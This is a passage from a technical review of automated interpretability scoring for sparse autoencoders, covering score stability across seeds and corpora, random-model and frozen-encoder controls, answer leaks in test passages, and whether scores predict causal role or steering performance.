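When he added that variation, the score was much less useful for comparing similar designs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and the automated interpretation score was not one of them. The test doesn't prove that the score misses real differences, because the four variants may have been equally easy to describe and three seeds give an imprecise estimate. It does suggest that even when a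 score is highly repeatable, the design that scores best can change after retraining.

### When a change in score is informative

Some of the instability across corpora may reflect the features themselves. A feature for programming syntax should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia, so a low ICC across the two wouldn't mean the scores were faulty. Van der Ben and colleagues make this point, and one of their examples illustrates it. The explainer described a feature in terms of bacteria and disease on the Pile, but computer viruses on GitHub code. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, so both descriptions worked fairly well, and "infection" might cover both.

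They argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both contain a lot of general web text. Changing the corpus always changes the passages and usually the explanation too, so the corpus effect probably includes the same kind of noise as a new draw from the same corpus.

The corpus also determines which features researchers can score. Of the Pythia-160M features in the sample, 258 were active in the Pile text and 215 in the Wikipedia text. Averages from different corpora would therefore cover different features unless the researchers restricted them to the 190 features that were active in all four corpora.

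### The proposed stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation under several conditions before interpreting its scores. The default is to change only the draw, which takes the fewest resources. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-k lift is at least 2. In their reporting checklist, they also recommend that authors who use a single draw acknowledge this as a limitation.

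The check is suitable for selecting individual features, but it can mislead researchers who are comparing averages. Detection on Pythia-160M would fail the check because its ICC across draws was low, although the average score hardly changed. A more direct check for comparing two dictionaries is to measure how much the difference between their average scores varies from draw to draw.

Simulation scores changed greatly between draws, even though the explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the software treats two texts as having the same meaning. Comparing explanations therefore cannot replace repeating the scoring.

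The study's percentages may not apply elsewhere, because it used one scorer and one layer per model, and some conditions had as few as 100 features. The researchers also didn't test every combination of corpus, draw, explainer and design, so they call their variance estimates approximate. They tested whether the scores are consistent, not whether a consistent score would measure interpretability.

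### Dictionaries from different seeds

Retraining an SAE changes more than rescoring its features, because retraining produces a new set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the two runs differed only in their random starting weights.

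To compare the dictionaries, they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

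By this definition, 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared between two seeds. Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and an activation penalty instead of TopK, so these figures don't apply directly to the small dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M.

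Average scores could be similar across seeds even if the dictionaries share few features. But features that appeared in more dictionaries had higher detection scores on average, much as Cunningham and colleagues had found for nearly identical features on Pythia-70M. A study that scores only recurring features would therefore overestimate the average for the whole dictionary.

Many features that don't recur are still easy to describe. One had a detection score of 0.865 with an explanation about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in the other dictionary scored 0.56 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A feature with a high score therefore may not appear in another training run.

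Features that don't recur seem to matter less to the model than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. An average over randomly chosen features weights every feature equally, so a difference in average score could come largely from features that contribute little.

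Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a structure that does recur. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent some property. One SAE might cover the plane with two directions, and another might use the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each rotated direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with either original direction. A slightly larger mismatch would make the features count as different, even though both SAEs had found the same plane.

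Changing the training method may make dictionaries more consistent across training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder, which estimates all feature activations in one step, with a separate sparse-coding calculation for each activation vector. This improved consistency on several vision and language models. If most features recurred, comparisons of matching features would cover much more of each dictionary.

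## Scores on random models and scores obtained without the explanation

Even a perfectly repeatable score could come from something other than what the model has learned. Control experiments check for this by removing something the score is supposed to depend on, such as the model's training or the written explanation. If the score stays high, then a high score isn't evidence about whatever was removed.

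### Models with random weights

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so an SAE can't find learned concepts in it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such transformers as null models for Pythia, at sizes from 70M to 6.9B. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

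- **Trained:** Pythia as released.
- **Step 0:** the checkpoint that EleutherAI saved before training began.
- **Randomised with new embeddings:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix they replace.
- **Randomised with trained embeddings:** the same, except that the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back keep their trained values.
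- **Noise control:** the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of each token, so that two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

The three random models are untrained, but they still receive information about the text because each word is always represented by the same input vector. The noise control is also untrained and receives no information about the text, so its scores should be at chance.

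The team used TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 random features from each SAE and scored those explanations, mainly by fuzzing. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

The noise control scored near chance, and the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Heap and colleagues present the scores as graphs, which they describe as follows:

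| Model | Random models compared with the trained model | Scores in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Similar curves, but relatively low scores | Lower |
| Pythia-160M | Similar | Lower |
| Pythia-410M | Scores fail to distinguish them | Lower |
| Pythia-1B | Similar | No overall decline |
| Pythia-6.9B | Overlapping curves, with a narrower gap than at 70M | Not described |

The trained model therefore stood out more at 70M than at 6.9B. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated random from trained one-layer transformers. A high score on Pythia-70M is better evidence of learning than the same score on Pythia-6.9B, but a researcher who compares trained and random models only at 70M could wrongly conclude that the scores are reliable on larger models.

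The narrowing might be due less to the models than to their dictionaries, which grow with the width of the residual stream. A feature in the largest dictionary is active on about one token in 8,200, compared with one in 1,024 in the smallest, and rarer features may be easier to describe whether or not the model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control, but their own checks give this explanation little support. On Pythia-160M, the versions kept their relative order as dictionaries grew from 16 to 128 times the residual width. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many features as dimensions, and four active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse but had similar interpretation scores.

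"Similar" scores may still differ slightly. If feature scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the average scores of two SAEs with 100 scored features each would have a 95% margin of about ±0.03, so a real gap of a few hundredths in one layer could go unnoticed. The main conclusion would hold despite such a gap. If a random network can produce a high average score, such a score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

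### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the random models to have simpler features than the trained ones, and measured this with the entropy of each feature's activations over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation across its most activating passages. If all the activation is on one token, H is zero. If it is spread evenly over eight different tokens, H is 3 with base-2 logarithms.

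In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise, and features mostly responded to one token or a few. For example, one feature from layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "trainers" in its top passages, whether they were about sports shoes, tennis coaches or medical simulators. By contrast, a layer 8 feature from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

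Abstract features should combine high entropy with a good explanation. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its features responded to many unrelated tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model clearly had features with both. In the random models, higher-entropy features tended to score worse. The average interpretation score doesn't show this difference because a feature for the word "trainers" and a feature for economic development can score equally well.

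When researchers compare methods on Pythia-70M, one method could have a higher average score because it finds more features for single words, which are easy to explain and which a random network would also produce. Reporting entropy next to the score would reveal this, and it requires no queries to a language model.

### What a random network keeps from its input

One reply to these results is that the SAEs were right. A random network still computes something, and an SAE may faithfully describe it. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and show how it could work. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few active features, with strengths z and directions given by the columns of a matrix D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives:

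Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer's output is still a sum of the same few features at the same strengths, but their directions have changed from the columns of D to those of WD. An SAE could therefore find these features about as well after the layer as before it. Text is a suitable input because any particular word is rare and each word has its own vector.

Real layers also include nonlinear steps. The team passed artificial data through a small random MLP and found that the outputs could be even easier to reconstruct from a few features than the inputs. This happened even with normally distributed inputs, which have no sparse structure to preserve. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The team leaves open which effect matters more in transformers.

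If the reply is correct, the scores accurately measure how easily a feature can be described, but they aren't evidence of what the model learned in training. Text about board games may be a partial exception. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to rare inputs as many language concepts do.

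### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Instead of randomising the language model, researchers can randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on a trained model. The team compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that restrict either the decoder or the encoder, which determines when each feature is active:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
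- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values is at least 0.8. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active per token. The interpretation score is how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicted whether each of 100 passages would activate a feature, half of which did. The classification column gives the accuracy of the best single feature, and the editing column measures how well changing the features alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

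| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretation score | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | Shown only in a graph | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | Above 0.7 for about 30% of features | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The abstract gives the Soft-Frozen Decoder's interpretation score as 0.87. The comparison used 200 features per SAE and a single training run. If the standard deviation between features is 0.1, the margin on the difference of 0.02 would be about ±0.02, not counting variation between seeds. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the gap is small than that there is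 no gap.

The significance of the near-tie depends on how random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is. The team calculates that the chance that any of its 73,728 directions can reach a given target direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can come fairly close without reaching the target. For example, if a random starting direction w₀ is perpendicular to a target u, as random directions nearly are in 2,304 dimensions, then 0.8w₀ + 0.6u is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder has room to learn a great deal.

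The encoder matters even more for interpretation scores, because they depend only on when a feature is active. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder can still learn to respond to meaningful inputs. Their scores therefore show that a dictionary can have readable features without accurate decoder directions, but not that random features are readable. The Frozen Encoder is a more direct test of whether random features are readable. Most of its features scored 0.7 or lower, although the explanations for its best features were coherent.

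The random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' study of Pythia-70M resemble a Frozen Encoder without learned thresholds. The Frozen Encoder would be a fairer baseline because it learns its thresholds from the data, as an SAE does. Nobody appears to have reported Frozen Encoder results for Pythia-70M, and the numbers from Gemma may not apply to that model.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined how decoder directions change in ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one SAE already had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. If SAEs often train this way, that might help explain why different seeds produce such different dictionaries.

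Another test used artificial data with known features. The team mixed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The data contain no text, so this test can't evaluate interpretation scores, but like Conjecture's earlier experiment, it shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features.

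### Correct answers from the position of a mark

A scorer may also be able to get the right answers without using the explanation at all. Chen found that some standard test passages give the answer away by how the software builds them. The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features along with their explanations and scores. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 1,001 stored runs of fuzzing, the test that asks whether marked tokens fit the explanation. The clue arises in four steps:

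1. The software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of these passages, the peak is on the ninth token, at the centre.
2. It marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. The marks therefore almost always include the centre token.
3. An inactive passage has no activations to mark, so the software marks a set number of tokens at random positions. It resets its random number generator each time, which produces the same positions in every passage of the same length. The centre is almost never one of them.
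4. A mark on the centre token therefore nearly always means that the right answer is "yes".

Two simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the passage score higher than the language models that did the stored scoring, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838. Predicting "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark gives 0.979. A rule based on the number of marks, which averages 1.9 in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones, gives 0.969.

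The figure of 0.979 depends partly on a reconstruction. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of marks in inactive passages, so it wouldn't affect the rule based on the number of marks. If those positions were random instead, a passage with 3.6 marks on 17 tokens would have a mark on the centre about 21% of the time, and the centre rule would reach 0.880. It would then no longer be clearly better than the language models, beating them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

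#### The clue in delphi

The stored runs are for GPT-2 Small, not Pythia. But Chen built test passages with the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's widely used scoring software, and found a related clue. By default, delphi doesn't centre its 32-token passages on the peak, which removes the first clue. However, it always marks the same token position in inactive passages, and only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there. A rule that answers "no" when that position is marked is right on every inactive passage and 95.7% of active ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.98.

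This is an example of a general limit. Suppose some pattern of marks appears in a share p of active passages and a share q of inactive ones. A rule based on that pattern has a balanced accuracy of:

½ (1 + |p − q|)

With p = 0.043 and q = 1, this gives 0.98. If every pattern of marks is equally common in active and inactive passages, no rule based on marks alone can do better than 0.5 on average. Chen therefore proposes copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active passage, but hasn't yet built such a test. Detection avoids the problem because the scorer sees no marks. SAEBench also centres its passages on the peak, but shows them unmarked.

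Chen found another flaw in delphi that could raise scores. Delphi uses the same random seed to select passages for explaining and for testing, so the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 active test passages for each feature. An explanation that fits only those ten would score higher than it should.

#### Whether scorers use the clue

A clue in the data does no harm if the scorer ignores it. Chen examined three language models' answers on the few passages where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each model. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages that had no mark on the centre, and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. They seem not to have relied on the centre clue, but 16 passages are too few to be sure. They were slightly more accurate on features where counting the marks worked well, so they may have used the count somewhat.

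In their Pythia experiments, Heap and colleagues based their scoring on delphi, and their noise control scored near chance. This is a further hint that Llama 3.1 70B did not exploit a similar clue in their passages, because doing so should have raised the control's score well above chance.

The clue could also change which features score highest. Chen had Jev predict activations for 49 features, first on the stored passages and then on ordinary web text cut at random points. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the two sets of passages also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive text. The two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and a test planned in advance did not show that the clue had reordered them. That test isn't very sensitive. With made-up rankings, it began to detect a problem only when the clue accounted for about 60% of the score.

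The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small text model to predict activations on stored passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. A copy given no explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that.

### Scores with the wrong explanation

Shuffling the explanations directly tests whether a scorer uses them. The researcher gives the scorer another feature's explanation and leaves the passages and marks unchanged. Any score that remains must come from the passages, from clues in how the software built them, or from chance matches between the wrong explanation and the text.

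| Test | Scorer | Right explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 49 GPT-2 Small SAE features | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, same features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Detection, 50 GPT-2 Small SAE features | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 |

In all four of Chen's tests, the score fell almost to chance when the explanations were shuffled. The simulation tests on SAE features used the randomly cut web text, on which the best rule based on a fixed token position scored only 0.015. These scorers were clearly using the explanations. A shuffled control shows only that the right explanation works better than one written for something else, not that it is a good explanation.

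Shuffling also tests only one scorer, and a different scorer might use clues the first one missed, so shuffling doesn't replace a search for rules that ignore the explanation. In OpenAI's published data on GPT-2 XL, the five most activating passages for each neuron always come first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so its scores are unaffected, but a future scorer that received them in order could use it to score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best rule that ignores the explanation alongside every score.

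### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

An explanation is more likely to be partly wrong than to describe a different feature altogether. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 scoring measures fall when an explanation is made too narrow or too broad. In its example, a neuron responds to pets, so "dogs" is too narrow and "animals" is too broad. A measure that checks only whether the inputs that activate the neuron fit the explanation gives "animals" a perfect score, while one that checks only whether the inputs that fit the explanation activate the neuron gives "dogs" a perfect score.

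Both tests start with a list of the inputs that contain the right concept. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of them, which simulates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random other inputs until the list is twice as long, which simulates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

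Many common measures fail when features are rare, as SAE features usually are. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. A perfect explanation fits exactly those 100, a narrow one fits 50 of them, and a broad one fits all 100 plus 100 others.

| Measure | Perfect | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
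| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The F1 score combines the share of active passages that fit the explanation with the share of fitting passages that are active. Balanced accuracy barely changes when the explanation is too broad, because the 100 inactive passages that wrongly fit it are only 1% of all 9,900 inactive passages. A typical detection test makes this insensitivity worse by sampling only a few inactive passages. If it samples 50, there is a 60% chance that none fits the broad explanation, which then scores the same as the perfect one.

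Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the area under the precision-recall curve and intersection over union passed both tests. Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, failed the Extra Labels test, as did correlation with top-and-random scoring. On real neurons, the score fell noticeably in 99.9% of Extra Labels tests with uniformly sampled inputs, but in only 60.3% when half the inputs were highly activating. The main Pythia-70M comparison used top-and-random scoring, so it may have scored broad explanations too highly.

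The team then applied the measures to neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and checked how reliably each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation scored highest at 0.88, while AUC scored 0.77 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

Uniform sampling is hard to use with SAE features because they are rarely active. One compromise is to keep the balanced test but choose some inactive passages that fit the explanation, such as passages about other animals for a pet feature. Another is to reweight the results to match how common active passages are in ordinary text, though the estimate will be noisy unless the test includes many inactive passages.

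### Controls for a comparison on Pythia-70M

No single control covers all of these problems. A comparison of two methods on a small model should apply each of the following controls to both, because a weakness that affects them equally may not change the difference between their scores.

| Control | Explanation of a high score that it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Same methods on a randomised Pythia-70M | The structure comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |
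| Noise in place of token vectors | The procedure gives high scores to any set of features |
| Frozen Encoder | Random directions with well-chosen thresholds do as well |
| Token entropy | The method simply finds more features for single words |
| Shuffled explanations | The scorer gets its answers without the explanation |
| Best rule that ignores the explanation | The test passages give the answers away |
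| Deliberately broad and narrow explanations | The measure can't detect common errors in explanations |

Most of these controls take little compute. Token entropy and simple rules need no language model, and shuffling the explanations only doubles the amount of scoring. The randomised model requires new dictionaries, but an SAE for Pythia-70M can take less than an hour to train. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones are a better choice than the step 0 checkpoint, because they keep the overall scale of the trained model's weights. Heap and colleagues found that SAE measurements for these random weights were closer to those for the trained model than measurements for the step 0 checkpoint were.

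The randomised model is most informative when researchers compare one method's lead over the other on the trained and randomised models. In the made-up example below, method A leads by 0.10 on the trained model, and the last two columns give two possible results for the randomised model.

| | Trained model | Randomised model, first case | Randomised model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
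| Method B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Lead of A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In both cases, both methods score higher on the trained model. In the first case, A's lead is the same without training, so there is no sign that A is better at finding what Pythia has learned. In the second, nearly all of the lead depends on training. Telling the two cases apart takes more data than the original comparison because the error comes from four averages instead of two. With 150 features per dictionary and the spread of simulation scores estimated earlier for Pythia-70M, the margin on the change in A's lead would be ±0.09, compared with ±0.064 for the lead itself. Scoring 300 features per dictionary would reduce the margin to ±0.064, not counting variation between seeds.

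## Whether the scores predict causal role, usefulness or results on larger models

An interpretation score depends only on when a feature is active and how strongly. Suppose two features always have equal activations, but the model's later layers respond only to the first one's direction. The same explanation would give both features the same score, although only the removal of the first would change the model's output. Features with high scores might still be more likely to have a causal role.

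### Editing a model through its features

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features allow more precise edits to a model's behaviour than principal components do. They used the residual stream at layer 11 of Pythia-410M and a task called indirect object identification. In a typical sentence, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model should name as Bob. The experiment has four steps:

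1. Run the model on a target sentence in which another name, such as Vanessa, replaces Bob, and record the feature activations c̄ at each token.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and record its feature activations c.
3. Choose a set of features F and edit the residual stream vector x at each token of the original sentence.
4. Measure how far the model's predictions are from its predictions for the target sentence, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

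The edit in step 3 is:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and the sum covers the features in F. An automated search over 50 sentences put the features in order, so that each further edit usually reduced the divergence. The team repeated the search for the principal components.

The SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer edits than PCA and a smaller total change to the activations. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The number of edits needed depends on the choice of directions. For example, if changing the name moves the activation vector by (3, 4), one edit to a feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) can make the whole change, but directions along the two axes need two edits.

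PCA has an advantage when the aim is a complete edit. Editing every SAE feature still leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the divergence levels off above zero, and at a higher value when the sparsity penalty is larger. A full set of principal components reconstructs everything, so the divergence can reach zero.

The experiment compares dictionaries, and the paper gives no interpretation scores for the Pythia-410M features, so the experiment can't show whether higher-scoring features had larger effects. It also covers only one behaviour and leaves out ICA, the baseline with the best interpretation scores on Pythia-70M.

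Cunningham and colleagues also traced what causes the closing-parenthesis feature in Pythia-70M to activate. They took 20 contexts in which it was strongly active, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and ranked those features by how much the parenthesis feature's activation fell. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of causes. Because they picked the feature by hand, the tree shows that some readable features have a causal role but not how many do.

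### Testing explanations that scored at least 0.8

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined OpenAI's explanations for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, whereas OpenAI's announcement gave just over 1,000.

To test each explanation, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the text that fit its explanation, and the explanation fit 50% of the text that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron explained as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one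 sentence but active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

These two percentages give an average F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but they make many errors. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while a simulation score gives more weight to strong activations.

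Among these neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score (95% interval about −0.21 to 0.01), so there is no sign that higher-scoring explanations were more accurate. But all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range can make it hard to detect a correlation across all neurons. An explanation that scores 0.8 may still be much better than one that scores 0.2.

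Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has five top passages, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If a fraction q of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one random passage exposes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the scoring set will miss the mistake more than 99% of the time. The main Pythia-70M comparison used the same mix of passages.

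In a second test, the researchers checked whether neurons have the causal role their explanations suggest. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt contains 2000 instead. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They found no task in which editing one neuron changed the model's behaviour this way, so they also edited groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked the neurons in a layer by the score of a matching explanation and edited the top few percent, then larger shares. On most tasks, editing these neurons had about as much effect as editing the same number of random ones. Only the neurons for numbers did better than random.

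Neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant tokens had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This baseline had the advantage of using the test inputs to choose neurons, but it shows that a better method could have found causal neurons.

This is the most direct evidence on whether interpretation scores predict causal role, and it is mostly negative. However, it concerns MLP neurons, and the scores might predict causal role better for SAE features. Nobody appears to have run the same test on SAE features from Pythia-70M.

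### Interpretation scores and steering

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations during text generation to push the text towards a concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher interpretation scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, with five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE, they scored 1,000 features with SAEBench's interpretation test and measured steering on 100 of those features with AxBench.

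They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation between interpretation score and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, the SAE with the higher interpretation score would also steer better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That figure includes pairs with very different interpretation scores, so the score is probably a weaker guide when the scores are close. But noise in either measure lowers the correlation, so the underlying relationship may be somewhat stronger.

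The relationship seems to depend on sparsity:

| Active features per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

Each correlation comes from 15 SAEs, and only the first is statistically significant. Wang and colleagues present these groups as a way to compare designs at matched sparsity, but each group also mixes three language models, so some of the 0.54 correlation could come from differences between the models. A researcher choosing between designs for one model at one sparsity would need the correlation among the five SAEs for that model and sparsity, which the paper doesn't report.

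#### Selecting features that change the output

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much they affect the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure starts from the average negative log probability of the k most likely tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

The researchers amplified one feature at a time and kept those that changed C the most in either direction. Selecting features this way roughly doubled the average steering score, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The method also beat an earlier selection method. The abstract gives the improvement over that method as 52.52%, but the averages in the paper's table imply 13% to 41%.

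The abstract also states that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes after selection. The reported correlation is −0.07, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07, but it compares the interpretation score with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score itself. Those can behave differently, as a made-up example shows:

| | Interpretation score | Steering before selection | Steering after selection | Improvement |
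|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| SAE B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 150% |

SAE A has the higher interpretation score and steers better both before and after feature selection, but selection improves its steering less. The published result shows that the score doesn't predict how much selection improves an SAE's steering. It leaves open whether the score predicts how well the selected features steer.

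### Simple baselines for detection and steering

Even if interpretation scores perfectly predicted which SAE is best for a task, another kind of method might do the task better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with several alternatives on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, taken from automatically written labels for SAE features. Methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector for passages without the concept from the average for passages with it.

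The table shows averages over the two layers. Detection scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.715 | 1.074 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.959 | 0.918 | 0.571 | 0.516 |
| Difference in means | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
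| Linear probe | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.093 | 0.104 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.149 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| PCA | 0.713 | 0.591 | 0.095 | 0.116 |

Prompting and difference in means beat SAEs at both concept detection and steering, but SAEs steered better than linear probes and PCA. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the automatic labels, which tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection results support this, because the average AUC across the four layers rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples instead of the automatic labels to choose the SAE feature for each concept.

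However, better detection did not mean better steering. The SAE features chosen with labelled examples steered slightly worse, and linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Interpretation scores measure how well a description matches a feature's activity on existing text, so there is little reason to expect them to predict steering closely.

#### A reply from 2026

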